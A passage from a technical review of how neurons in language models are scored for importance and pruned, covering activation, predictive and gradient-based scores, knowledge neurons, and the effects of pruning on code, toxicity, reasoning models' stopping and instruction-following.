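Equal spread is also a strong assumption, since neurons with larger activations often vary more. If A's spread is 0.3 and B's is 0.1, the standardised differences become −1 and −2, and A ranks higher on both scores. The ratio can mislead for neurons that are almost inactive. Mean activations of 0.001 on target text and 0.0001 on other text give a ratio of about 10 (if $\epsilon$ is tiny), although the neuron may contribute almost nothing on either.

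A third version leaves out the division altogether. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, call it the probeless ranking, because it needs no trained classifier, or probe. They group words by a label such as past or present tense, compute the mean activation $q(z)$ for each label $z$, and add up the absolute differences between the means:

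$$r_n = \sum_{z,z'} |q_n(z) - q_n(z')|$$

The method needs only averaging and sorting, and it works with more than two labels. But neurons with a large natural range tend to score highest, and the absolute value discards the direction of the difference. The "neurons" in this study are the 768 entries of a word's vector, not the middle units of a feed-forward layer. Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, also rank neurons by a plain difference of means, using the values before the nonlinear function. They examined two neurons in a small model, Gemma-2b-it. Both were highly active on programming keywords and operators but also had positive values on numbers, so a high score for code did not mean they responded only to code.

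None of these scores measures what a neuron does to the model's output. A neuron can be very active and still have output weights close to zero. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) therefore multiplies each neuron's activation by the length of its output column. It argues against using gradients because they depend on a chosen loss or target answer and can be noisy. But the score doesn't account for the column's direction, and a long column may point in a direction that later layers don't use.

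### Predicting the answer from one neuron

Another approach is to treat each neuron as a tiny classifier and measure how often it gets the answer right. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, did this with RoBERTa-base. They first adapted the model to each task by prompt tuning, which freezes all the model's weights and trains only a few artificial input vectors, called soft prompts, that the model receives ahead of the text. For a task with two possible answers, such as positive or negative sentiment, they then scored each neuron in four steps:

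1. Average the neuron's activation at one soft-prompt position over the training examples. This is its baseline.
2. On separate examples, read an activation above the baseline as "positive" and one below it as "negative", and compute the accuracy, Acc.
3. Take the larger of Acc and 1 − Acc. A neuron that is reliably low on positive reviews is just as informative as one that is reliably high.
4. Keep the best soft-prompt position, repeat with five separately trained sets of prompts, and average the results.

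As a formula, with $P_i$ for the $i$-th set of prompts, the score is

$$\text{Pred}(n) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\max_{p \in P_i}\,\max\big(\text{Acc}(n,p),\, 1-\text{Acc}(n,p)\big)$$

A neuron that is right on 20% of examples therefore scores 0.8. A useless neuron scores slightly above 0.5, since step 3 rules out scores below 0.5 and step 4 picks the position that scores highest by chance. For tasks with more than two answers, Wang and colleagues split the task into two-way decisions and combined the best neurons for each. The method needs labelled examples and five rounds of prompt tuning, so it takes much more work than comparing averages. It suits classification better than open-ended skills such as writing code.

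Wang and colleagues used the scores to build the pruned model in the table. In the top nine of RoBERTa's twelve layers, they kept only the 2% of neurons with the highest scores and fixed the other 98% at their baseline activations. The pruned model still performed very well.

| Task | Prompt tuning, full model | Top neuron or neurons as classifier | Prompt tuning, pruned model |
|---|---|---|---|
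| SST-2 (sentiment) | 91.8% | 91.6% | 89.3% |
| IMDB (sentiment) | 91.6% | 92.0% | 87.6% |
| Tweet (sentiment, three-way) | 70.0% | 56.0% | 69.0% |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 76.8% | 74.7% | 70.0% |
| QNLI (does this sentence answer the question?) | 85.7% | 86.0% | 81.0% |
| AG News (topic) | 98.8% | 98.9% | 99.8% |
| DBpedia (topic) | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.0% |

When one neuron classifies 91.6% of reviews correctly, its activation reflects the processing that the rest of the model has already done on each review, so the neuron is not doing sentiment analysis by itself.

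The pruning result is better evidence that the chosen neurons matter. A neuron with a fixed activation adds the same vector every time, so Wang and colleagues could fold the frozen neurons into the layer's biases. This left the model with 66.6% of its parameters and made it 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. The largest loss in accuracy was 6.8 points, on MNLI. It was a gentler test than deletion because the frozen neurons kept their average contribution instead of dropping to zero, the lowest three layers were not pruned, and the soft prompts were trained to suit the pruned model. A model that kept a random 2% would be the natural control for the ranking.

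Wang and colleagues did use a control in another test, in which they added random noise to neurons' activations. Accuracy fell much faster when they started with the highest-scoring neurons than when they went in random order. Adding noise to neurons chosen for one sentiment task also hurt the other sentiment tasks more than unrelated ones.

They also argue that these neurons come from pre-training, not from prompt tuning. With random, untrained prompts, the best neuron in the pre-trained model still reached 78.1% on SST-2, against 52.8% in a model with random weights. On the Tweet task, the figures were 48.2% and 48.3%, so that comparison doesn't support the claim. All of this work used one model and English classification tasks.

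Predictive scores typically err by finding information that is present in a neuron but that the model doesn't use. Probes that combine many neurons are even more prone to this error. A probe's accuracy also depends heavily on what the probe itself can learn. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, trained classifiers to identify parts of speech from chosen neurons in the language model BERT. Accuracy was 98% with 100 neurons from the best ranking and 92% with 100 random neurons. Antverg and Belinkov found that one kind of classifier sometimes did better with a deliberately reversed ranking than another kind did with its own best ranking.

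Fan and colleagues proposed instead judging each ranking method by how well it agrees with the others. Of the six they compared, the probeless method agreed most with the rest. But methods can agree because they share a flaw, and all six measure only what activations contain.

### Estimating deletion from gradients

Gradient scores estimate the effect of deletion for every weight at once. The estimate comes from a Taylor expansion, which predicts a function's value at one point from its slope and curvature at another. Let $L(w)$ be the loss as a function of a single weight, with everything else fixed. Deleting the weight moves it from $w$ to 0, so

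$$L(0) = L(w) - w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} + \frac{1}{2}w^2\,\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w^2} - \dots$$

Keeping only the first two terms on the right gives

$$L(0) - L(w) \approx -w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

and the usual score is the absolute value, $|w\,\partial L/\partial w|$. A weight of 0.5 with a slope of −0.2 has a predicted loss increase of 0.1.

The same steps work for a neuron's activation $a$ and give $|a\,\partial L/\partial a|$. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016) proposed this score for image networks, and *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) points out that it is the weight criterion applied to activations. In a feed-forward layer, a neuron's activation and its column of output weights affect the loss only through their product, so on any one token $a\,\partial L/\partial a$ equals the sum of $w\,\partial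 L/\partial w$ over the column.

The approximation treats the loss as a straight line from $w$ to 0. Suppose the loss is $1 + 4(w-0.5)^2$ and training has brought the weight to its best value, 0.5. The slope there is zero, so the score is zero, but deleting the weight raises the loss from 1 to 2. The curvature term would have given the correct increase of $\frac{1}{2} \times 0.5^2 \times 8 = 1$.

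In 1989, Le Cun and colleagues assumed the network was at a minimum, so they dropped the slope term and kept the curvature. But real networks are seldom exactly at a minimum. *Taxonomy of Saliency Metrics for Channel Pruning* (2019) reports that zero gradients are rare in image networks and that including the slope term improved pruning significantly. The slope term is also worth keeping when scoring for a skill, because even a model at a minimum for its whole training mixture would not usually be at a minimum for arithmetic alone.

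Even with curvature included, the expansion is reliable only for small changes. The survey *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) notes that the expansion assumes constant curvature along the whole path to zero. Deleting a large weight moves the network far from its original parameters, and deleting thousands of weights together moves it even farther.

Computing the full curvature of a large model is impractical, so researchers often substitute the mean squared gradient, also known as the empirical Fisher information:

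$$F_w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\partial L_j}{\partial w}\right)^2$$

Here $L_j$ is the loss on example $j$. If the slopes on two examples are +3 and −3, their average is 0 but their mean square is 9, so the score still picks up a weight that affects the two examples in opposite ways. The Fisher score measures sensitivity to a small change in a weight and doesn't include the weight's size, so a tiny weight can score highly even though setting it to zero hardly changes it. *An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning* (2025) multiplies the gradients by the weights before squaring, which comes closer to measuring the effect of deleting a weight.

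Salim and colleagues compute both kinds of score for whole neurons and attention heads by adding up the scores of their weights. For weight times gradient, they take the absolute value of each weight's score before adding. If deleting one weight is predicted to raise the loss by 0.3 and deleting another is predicted to lower it by 0.3, the two together add 0.6 to the total, even though the predicted effect of deleting both is zero. This can make large units with many cancelling effects look more important than they are.

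The accuracy of the estimates depends on the unit. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019) found significant agreement between the first-order score and the true effect of removing neurons from image networks. In the language model that Michaud and colleagues pruned, such estimates were fairly good for neurons but close to useless for residual-stream entries.

Scoring weights takes one backward pass over the examples, which requires far less compute than deleting units one by one. It needs a loss, and therefore target text or a target answer. It also needs extra memory, because a slope for every weight takes up as much room as the weights themselves. *Resource-Efficient Pruning for Transformer via Low-Rank Importance Estimation* (2026) argues that earlier shortcuts have not solved the memory problem.

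Attribution patching compares a neuron's activation with its activation on a matched input instead of with zero, so the score is the difference between the two activations times the gradient. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of choosing a verb after "keys" or "key". Many neurons respond differently to the two nouns, but only those that also affect the choice of verb have a large gradient. Because the two inputs are almost identical, the score is much less likely to reflect topic or layout. However, somebody has to construct the pairs, which is easy for grammar but hard for a broad skill such as programming.

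### Knowledge neurons and their critics

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, used gradients to look for the neurons behind single facts, such as Dublin being the capital of Ireland. Instead of taking the slope at one point, they raised the neuron's activation from 0 to its actual value $\bar{a}$ and collected the slopes along the way. With $P$ for the probability of the correct answer, the score is

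$$\text{Attr}(n) = \bar{a}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha\bar{a})}{\partial a}\,d\alpha$$

This method is called integrated gradients. For a single neuron with everything else fixed, the integral equals $P(\bar{a}) - P(0)$, the probability lost by setting the neuron to zero. The score therefore no longer relies on the straight-line assumption. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral with 20 steps.

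They also tried to filter out neurons that respond to the wording of a question. Each fact had an average of about nine differently worded prompts. For each prompt, they kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the top one. They then kept only the neurons shared by at least 70% of the prompts, adjusting that threshold until two to five neurons remained on average. In BERT, this took 13.3 seconds per fact and left about four neurons.

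Setting the neurons chosen by the gradient score to zero reduced the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. When neurons were chosen by activation alone, with the same filtering, zeroing them reduced the probability by 1.47%, and doubling them also reduced it, by 1.27%. Pairs of facts about different relations shared an average of 0.09 neurons under the gradient score and 1.92 under the activation score. The activation score had mostly selected neurons that are active whatever the input.

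Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, accept that such neurons exist but dispute that they hold knowledge. They ran the same search on grammar and found one neuron in BERT for the plural words "these" and "those" and another for "this" and "that". Zeroing the plural neuron made plural words in general less likely, including "two" and "several". It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which is not a plural word but often appears before plural nouns. They conclude that the neurons hold patterns of which words go together.

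Their other objection is that the effect is small. Editing the grammar neurons reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a right and a wrong form. For facts, they cite tests by other researchers in which edits to knowledge neurons produced the intended answer only 1.66% to 47.86% of the time. A 29% drop in probability takes a confident answer from 0.90 to 0.64, and the model still gives that answer. The neurons therefore contribute to the fact, but they are seldom necessary for a correct answer, which is what matters for a skill.

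According to *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026), researchers have since used the same method to look for neurons tied to social bias and to particular languages and cultures. That study selects neurons using one set of legal examples and suppresses them on another, which prevents a chance fit to the first set from being mistaken for a real effect.

### Why a high score still needs a deletion test

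In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, the broadest recent comparison of scores, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) judged the scores by deleting neurons. They scored the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B on a million prompts, grouped neurons that often scored highly together, and then tested the groups on 852,263 prompts. They counted a group as explaining a prompt if deleting it changed the prediction substantially, while keeping it and deleting nearly all the other feed-forward neurons in the same layers did not.

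| Score used to find the groups | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × gradient | 9.04% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Shuffled groups (control) | 2.91% |
| Activation × length of output column | 2.74% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |

Activation-only scores did no better than shuffled groups, and the length of the output column added almost nothing. This is strong evidence against raw activation, but weaker evidence against the ratio and the difference of means, because those compare two kinds of text and none of the scores tested here did. The test also favours gradients somewhat, because it measures changes in the same next-token predictions that the gradients are computed from.

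A low score can also be misleading. One group of six neurons makes words that begin with a vowel more likely after "an". With the other feed-forward neurons in those layers mostly switched off, Shilov and colleagues deleted every combination of the six and measured the change in the prediction by KL divergence, which is zero when nothing changes. Removing any single neuron left the divergence at 0.06 to 0.07, about the same as with all six present, whereas removing all six raised it to 4.56. Each neuron would therefore seem irrelevant if deleted alone, even using the exact deletion score. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) addresses this by also deleting neurons in pairs, but the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable.

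Scores also go out of date as a model is pruned. When Salim and colleagues removed 10% of a model's units and rescored the rest, the new ranking correlated with the old one at 0.95 to 0.98. After they removed 50%, the correlation was 0.69 to 0.77, and most of the changes in rank were in the middle of the ranking.

Scores also depend on the comparison text. Siam and colleagues compared mathematics with encyclopedia questions and everyday conversation, and left out code because mathematics and code may use some of the same parts of the network. A neuron that responds to numbers or symbols in any context would score as a mathematics neuron under that comparison.

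Scores can also reflect the format of a prompt rather than the skill it tests. Siam and colleagues recorded activations only on the prompts, not on the answers the model went on to write, so their scores reflect how the model processes a word problem, including how it recognises one, and only indirectly how it solves it. A useful control would keep the layout and the numbers but change the task, for example by asking the model to copy the first number instead of adding the two. In a similar check, Wang and colleagues replaced the label words the model had to output with random words, and the neuron rankings stayed much the same, with an average correlation of 0.87.

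Deleting neurons tests whether the model depends on them, but the result can depend on how they are deleted. Antverg and Belinkov zeroed 50 of the 768 vector entries that their ranking linked to grammatical gender in Spanish, and only 1% of the model's predictions became wrong. When they instead shifted the same 50 entries towards their typical values for the opposite gender, 49% became wrong, and in 37% of all cases the model produced the right word in the wrong gender. The entries clearly affected gender, even though zeroing them had almost no effect on the predictions.

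## What pruning takes away: the skill or the ability to show it

A model that scores badly after pruning may have lost the skill, or it may still reach the solution but fail to deliver it, for example because it never stops writing. In the second case, fine-tuning has much less to repair.

### Removing the ability to predict code

Pochinkov and Schoots tried to delete coding skill from several families of language model while keeping everything else. They ran each model on samples of code and of general text, 100,000 next-token predictions at a time. They ranked the feed-forward neurons by the ratio score described earlier, deleted the top 2%, rescored the rest, and repeated until none remained after 50 rounds. At each round they recorded how often the model's most probable next token was correct.

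In OPT-6.7B, a Meta model with about 6.7 billion parameters, pruning that lowered accuracy on general text by 5% lowered accuracy on code by about 35% of its original value. With further pruning, the total falls reached 20% on general text and about 80% on code. Pruning was therefore most selective at the start, when code accuracy fell about seven times as much as general accuracy, compared with only about three times as much during the further pruning.

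The same gap appears in perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among eight tokens. Perplexity rose 64-fold on code and twofold on general text, so the average loss rose by 4.16 on code and 0.69 on general text.

How well pruning can isolate a skill depends on which other skills it has to leave intact. Pochinkov and Schoots could remove bird recognition from image models with little harm to the other classes. They found it harder to separate Python from code in general than to separate code from general text. Programming languages have a lot in common, and the general code collection includes Python, which would make the two even harder to separate unless they filtered it out.

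Predicting the next token of a program is very different from writing a working program. Many tokens in code are spaces, line breaks and brackets, so a model could lose a lot of accuracy just by becoming worse at layout. Pochinkov and Schoots partly addressed this with a second measure, which ignores the 50 most common tokens and counts a prediction as correct if the right token is among the model's top ten. Pruning looked slightly more selective by this measure, so the damage went beyond punctuation. They didn't test whether the pruned models could write working programs.

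### Feed-forward neurons against attention neurons

Pochinkov and Schoots also tried pruning the attention neurons inside each head. To compare the two kinds of pruning, they recorded the largest gap in any round between the drop on code and the drop on general text. A bigger gap means more selective pruning.

| Model | Gap when pruning feed-forward neurons | Gap when pruning attention neurons |
|---|---|---|
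| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 |

Pruning feed-forward neurons was clearly more selective than pruning attention neurons in three of the models. In Pythia there was practically no difference. Attention neurons led by 0.4 points on one measure, and feed-forward neurons led by 1.3 points on the measure that skips common tokens. Removing whole attention heads worked worst in all three models where it was tried, with a gap of only 15 to 19 points on the measure that skips common tokens.

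Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that Pythia's result comes from training without dropout, a technique that switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step. OPT, Galactica and RoBERTa were trained with dropout, which may push feed-forward neurons to specialise. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected dropout to spread each skill over more neurons instead, making it harder to remove. Their explanation is only a hypothesis, because the four models also differ in training data and design details. Training two copies of one model, one with dropout and one without, would test it properly.

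The ranking also depends on which skill is removed. In the reverse task, keeping code and removing general text, some ways of choosing attention neurons did worse than choosing at random.

### When a broken model passes the test

The same method seemed to work well on toxic language. Pochinkov and Schoots pruned 6.5% of the attention neurons in GPT-2 Large, and the share of toxic comments it generated fell from 3.5% to 0.3%. The model's perplexity on encyclopedia text rose only from 18.0 to 18.5. In Llama-2-7B, removing 0.5% each of the feed-forward and attention neurons reduced the share from 1.5% to zero. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, fell only from 33.6% to 33.0%.

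After a second pruning round of the same size, Llama-2-7B's MMLU accuracy dropped to 0% and its perplexity rose above 100,000. The share of clearly toxic comments stayed at zero because the model was now producing garbled text, so that measure alone would wrongly suggest that the model had unlearned toxicity without other damage. Pruning only attention neurons did not cause the collapse, so Pochinkov and Schoots suspect that they had deleted a few feed-forward neurons with very large activations. That would fit the super weights described earlier, which nearly every skill depends on.

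Scores on the retain set reveal a failure this large, but they can't show whether a model that still handles general text has lost its knowledge of programming or only its ability to handle text laid out like code. Pochinkov and Schoots raise this question without answering it. They also suspect that pruning removes a skill more thoroughly than methods that only hide it. Retraining the pruned models would have been a natural test, but they didn't try it because they judged it too expensive.

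### Blocking a skill without deleting anything

Li and colleagues later tried to suppress skills by changing what happens while the model runs, leaving its weights alone. Their first method, Neuron Adjust, records the range of values that each neuron takes before its nonlinear function, once on the skill to be removed and once on the skill to be kept. It models each range as a bell curve, with mean $\mu_f$ and standard deviation $\sigma_f$ for the unwanted skill and $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$ for the other. If a new value $v$ fits the unwanted skill's curve better, the method will usually replace it with

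$$v_{\text{new}} = \mu_r - \sigma_r\,\frac{v-\mu_f}{\sigma_f}$$

Suppose code is the unwanted skill, and a neuron averages 3 on code and 0 on mathematics, with a standard deviation of 1 on both. A value of 4 is one standard deviation above the average for code, so the method would replace it with −1, one standard deviation below the average for mathematics. It does so with a probability that rises with how much better the value fits code than mathematics, which here is over 99.9%.

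Their second method, Key Space Detection, uses all the neurons of a feed-forward layer together. It draws a box around the activations that the unwanted skill produces, extending a set number of standard deviations from the average in every direction. If a new prompt's activations land inside the box, the system stops the model and prints "Your query is not valid." In the last layer of Llama-3-8B, a box of 15 to 20 standard deviations contained nearly all the mathematics prompts and none of the coding prompts.

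Li and colleagues report that Key Space Detection lowered performance on the target skill by more than 80% in most of their tests and on other skills by less than 10%. They ran each experiment three times and reported the best result. But the model still has the skill, since its weights are unchanged and switching off the detector fully restores performance without any training. We can therefore infer almost nothing about what the model can do from a near-zero score after this kind of unlearning.

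Li and colleagues used selective pruning as a baseline. It removed mathematics and kept coding, but when they tried to remove coding and keep mathematics, the models produced nonsense even with only 0.01% of their neurons removed (about 46 neurons in a model the size of Llama-3-8B). They attribute this to neurons that coding and mathematics share. Such severe damage from so few deletions looks more like the collapse of Llama-2-7B, which probably came from removing a handful of neurons that the whole model depends on.

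### Reasoning models that don't stop

In both of those collapses the output was visibly garbled. A pruned model can also write sensible working, reach the right answer and still score zero. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, using reasoning models. These models write a long chain of working, produce a special token to mark its end, and then give a final answer. The researchers pruned six of them, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, to compress them rather than to remove a skill. Their main method, SparseGPT, zeroes individual weights in one pass and adjusts the surviving weights to compensate. Each model could write up to 16,384 tokens per problem, and an answer counted only if the model finished within that limit.

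They first checked how the pruned model did on problems that the unpruned model had solved. They tested a model with 7 billion parameters on the two hardest levels of MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, at sparsities of 50% and 60% (sparsity is the share of weights set to zero). At the higher sparsity, the proportion of unfinished attempts rose from 3.8% to 16.8%, while the proportion of finished but wrong answers rose only from 4.5% to 5.4%. Nearly all of the extra failures were therefore unfinished attempts.

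The other two tests are less clear-cut. AIME-25 is a set of 30 competition problems, and LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

| 7B model | Correct | Unfinished | Finished but wrong | Accuracy when finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, 50% sparsity | 92% | 4% | 4% | 95% |
| MATH-500, 60% | 78% | 17% | 5% | 94% |
| MATH-500, 70% | 26% | 67% | 7% | 79% |
| AIME-25, 50% | 64% | 18% | 18% | 78% |
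| AIME-25, 60% | 44% | 28% | 28% | 62% |
| AIME-25, 70% | 13% | 73% | 14% | 48% |
| LiveCodeBench, 50% | 65% | 11% | 24% | 73% |
| LiveCodeBench, 60% | 25% | 48% | 27% | 48% |
| LiveCodeBench, 70% | 0% | 100% | 0% | – |

Accuracy among finished code answers fell from 73% to 48% as sparsity rose from 50% to 60%, so the model was getting worse at programming as well as at finishing its answers. The AIME results are harder to interpret because they cover few problems and answers vary from run to run. Even with 10% of its weights removed, the model repeated just 71% of the unpruned model's correct AIME solutions.

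Scoring only finished answers also overstates a damaged model's ability. Easy problems need less working, so the model is more likely to finish them. The 94% on MATH-500 may therefore partly reflect which problems were counted. It would be fairer to match the problems by difficulty or examine the unfinished attempts.

### What the unfinished attempts contain

To test whether pruned models failed because they ran out of tokens, Nguyen and colleagues let unfinished AIME attempts continue to 65,536 tokens, four times the original limit. At 50% sparsity, 36 of the 7B model's 51 unfinished attempts then ended, but only two gave the right answer. At 60%, ten of 68 ended and none was right, and at 70% none of the 97 ended.

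This result is evidence against the idea that the pruned model usually had the answer and just needed to output it. However, these attempts covered all 30 AIME problems, including many that the unpruned model couldn't solve either. The unpruned model also left 24 attempts unfinished; 20 of them finished when allowed to run longer, but none was correct.

The results on MATH-500 are more favourable. Nguyen and colleagues searched the unfinished attempts for the correct answer in a sentence that presented it as a result, such as one beginning "thus the answer". At 60% sparsity they found it in 41.4% of the 7B model's unfinished attempts and 39.2% of the 14B model's. When the 7B model reached the answer, it typically first did so after roughly 2,100 tokens, about 13% of the way through, and then went back over earlier work for the remaining 14,000. A separate language model checked 250 attempts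 and agreed with the automatic search on 96% of them.

They then estimated how much accuracy would return if those stated answers counted. For the 7B model at 60% sparsity, the score would rise from 70.2% to 75.2%, recovering about a third of the drop from the unpruned model's 85.1%. But this estimate doesn't match their count of stated answers. If 41.4% of the unfinished attempts contained the answer, counting them should add about 9 points, or three-fifths of the loss. Their description of the estimate is inconsistent about how strictly they defined a stated answer, which could explain the difference.

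Even the higher figure leaves a sizeable part of the loss unexplained. It is also somewhat inflated, because a model that states several candidate answers gets credit if any of them is right. But the count misses any attempts that fell into a loop just before reaching a solution the model could have found.

### Replaying correct solutions

Another way to separate the two kinds of loss is to give the pruned model a solution instead of having it write one. Nguyen and colleagues fed it the unpruned model's correct solutions, token by token, and measured the probability it gave to the end-of-working token at the point where the unpruned model had stopped. On MATH-500, the pruned 7B model's probability for that token was 0.996 at 50% sparsity, 0.924 at 60% and 0.040 at 70%.

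At up to 60% sparsity, the model still recognised the end of a good solution. At 70%, the end token was still billions of times more probable there than at earlier points in the same text, but it was no longer more probable than the alternatives. Another 7B model, OpenThinker3, still gave the end token a probability of 0.58 at 70% sparsity, yet it left 99% of its own attempts unfinished, so recognising the end of a solution is not enough for a model to finish its own.

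Replay is an easy test because it gives the damaged model a perfect solution up to the last step. A model could pass without being able to write any of the earlier steps. Passing shows that one component of the skill has survived, which helps identify what failed, but not that the whole skill is intact.

The pruned models seem to go wrong by repeating themselves. Nguyen and colleagues looked at points in the solutions that showed signs of reconsidering, often a word like "wait", and compared two 32-token continuations, one repeating the previous paragraph and one moving on. They subtracted the log-probability of moving on from that of repeating. For the 7B model on AIME, the difference was −15.3 before pruning, −9.6 at 60% sparsity and −5.0 at 70%. Moving on was still more likely after pruning, but by a much smaller margin. The same shift appeared at paragraphs with no sign of reconsidering,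 so pruning had made repetition more likely in general.

The same pattern appeared when the models wrote freely from a point where the text already contained enough to give the answer. In the unpruned 7B model, a non-repetitive paragraph was followed by a repetitive one 2.6% of the time. At 70% sparsity, that rose to 8.5%. After a repetitive paragraph, the pruned model repeated again 31% of the time, compared with 3% before pruning. Small changes in the choice of the next paragraph add up over thousands of tokens.

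### Getting the answer out without retraining

If the working already contains the answer, a push towards finishing should raise the score without any change to the weights. The simplest push is to cut the model off after a fixed number of tokens, insert the end-of-working token and prompt it for an answer. Nguyen and colleagues used this as a baseline. They also developed a steering method, which adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in one layer at every token:

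$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the token's vector in the residual stream and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. To find $v$, they let a pruned model continue the same partial solution many times. They averaged its internal vectors over the continuations that finished, then subtracted the average over those that ran to the limit. Since each comparison started from identical text, the difference mostly reflects whether the model finished or looped, not the topic of the problem.

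They compared these methods with masked LoRA, which trains the pruned model but leaves the deleted weights at zero. The training data was a set of correct mathematics solutions written by the unpruned 14B model. These are the results at 60% sparsity:

| Model and test | Pruned | Forced to answer | Steered | Masked LoRA | Unpruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, MATH-500 | 70.2% | 75.0% | 73.7% | 74.8% | 85.1% |
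| 14B, MATH-500 | 67.6% | 70.8% | 72.5% | 79.0% | 88.4% |
| 7B, LiveCodeBench | 14.7% | 16.3% | 19.5% | 33.4% | 59.2% |
| 14B, LiveCodeBench | 37.6% | 38.9% | 42.9% | 51.8% | 73.2% |

On mathematics, cutting off the 7B model's response and forcing it to answer recovered as much performance as fine-tuning did. Someone who tested only fine-tuning might have credited it with restoring about a third of the lost skill, although the model could achieve a gain of that size without training.

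On code, by contrast, steering recovered 4.8 of the 44.5 points that the 7B model had lost on LiveCodeBench, and training recovered 18.7. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that heavier pruning removes some of the ability itself, which only a change to the weights can restore. That seems right, but the training data was mathematics, so the models probably didn't relearn programming from it. They more likely recovered something general, such as the ability to keep a long argument on track.

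Some of the 7B model's gain may also be new ability learned from the larger model that wrote the solutions. This is less likely for the 14B model, because its teacher was its own unpruned version.

Steering mainly affected stopping. At 60% sparsity, it turned 36.1% of the 7B model's unfinished MATH-500 attempts into correct ones. Rerunning the models without steering, using a different random seed, corrected 17.1% of unfinished attempts across the three sizes tested. For attempts that had finished with wrong answers, steering was no better than a rerun (31.2% against 31.9%). The overall gains were small, averaging 3.7 points across the six models at 60% sparsity. Steering also raised the scores of unpruned models by 1.6 points, so not all of the improvement comes from repairing pruning damage.

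### Does instruction-following go first?

Salim and colleagues looked for the same distinction in ordinary chat models by removing whole neurons and attention heads. They pruned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by 10% to 70% and ran three groups of tests. Instruction-following declined first. By 30% pruning, the score on IFEval, which tests whether responses obey explicit instructions, had dropped from 0.74 to 0.41, and the model had largely lost the ability to produce data in a required format. Knowledge and reasoning scores declined more steadily and were still above half their original level at 50% pruning. The ability to predict ordinary text lasted longest.

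The order partly reflects how the tests work. IFEval requires a model to write a whole response. Most of the knowledge tests are multiple choice, and evaluation software commonly scores these by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the options, so the model doesn't have to write anything coherent. Guessing also earns 25% on average on four-choice questions, so it is easier to keep half of the original score.

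Whether instruction-following goes first also depends on the data the experimenters used to choose which units to delete. In separate runs, Salim and colleagues scored the units on either book text or GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and measured the damage before any retraining.

| Test | Text used to choose deletions | Unpruned | 10% pruned | 30% pruned | 50% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
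| Word problems | Books | 72.3% | 18.7% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| Word problems | Word problems | 72.3% | 70.8% | 50.6% | 19.6% |
| Instructions | Books | 76.4% | 70.2% | 53.2% | 28.1% |
| Instructions | Word problems | 76.4% | 70.9% | 54.6% | 30.9% |

With book text, arithmetic had collapsed at 10% pruning while instruction-following had hardly changed, so instruction-following was not always the first skill to go. With word problems, the two skills declined at a similar pace. Instruction-following fell by about the same amount in both cases, which supports the view that it depends on parts of the network that neither kind of text protects.

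Salim and colleagues argue that much of the drop on word problems is a failure to respond properly rather than a loss of mathematical ability. To check, they sorted the wrong answers into coherent ones and degenerate ones, which were stuck in repetition. An answer counted as degenerate if a standard compression program could shrink it to less than 30% of its size, or if a single three-word sequence made up more than half of it. The unpruned model produced degenerate text on 0.3% of the word problems, compared with 27% at 50% pruning.

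That is a big increase, but degenerate text accounted for only 30% of the failures at that level, and the other 70% were coherent answers that were wrong. When they used word problems to choose what to delete, accuracy at 50% pruning fell from 72.3% to 19.6%, but only about 10% of the answers were degenerate, so repetition can't explain most of that loss. The split between degenerate and coherent failures is a rough guide at best, because a coherent answer can still result from a failure to follow the instructions, and repetitive text can come from a model that can no longer work out the next step.

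### What instruction data brings back

The recovery runs test this more directly. If the pruned models can still do arithmetic but have trouble responding to instructions, training them on general instructions should improve both scores. Salim and colleagues retrained the pruned models on Alpaca (a collection of everyday instructions), on word problems, or on a mixture of the two. Alpaca gave the largest average gain across their tests, but it was only 0.010 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.009 for the mixture and 0.005 for word problems alone. Most of the improvement was in instruction-following.

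Training on instruction data improved instruction-following but did not recover arithmetic. In models whose deletions had been chosen using word problems, it raised the average IFEval score from 51.7% to 56.8%, while the average score on word problems went from 48.2% to 47.8%. Training on word problems also left that score at 47.8%. These averages cover five levels of pruning, from 10% to 50%. The results are hard to reconcile with the idea that poor instruction-following was holding arithmetic back.

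The evidence that a skill is beyond recovery is also limited, because each result comes from a single run and the retraining was light, with a low learning rate and little data. A failure to recover the skill under those conditions shows only that a general repair of the model's responses was not enough to reveal it.

### Changing the form of the question

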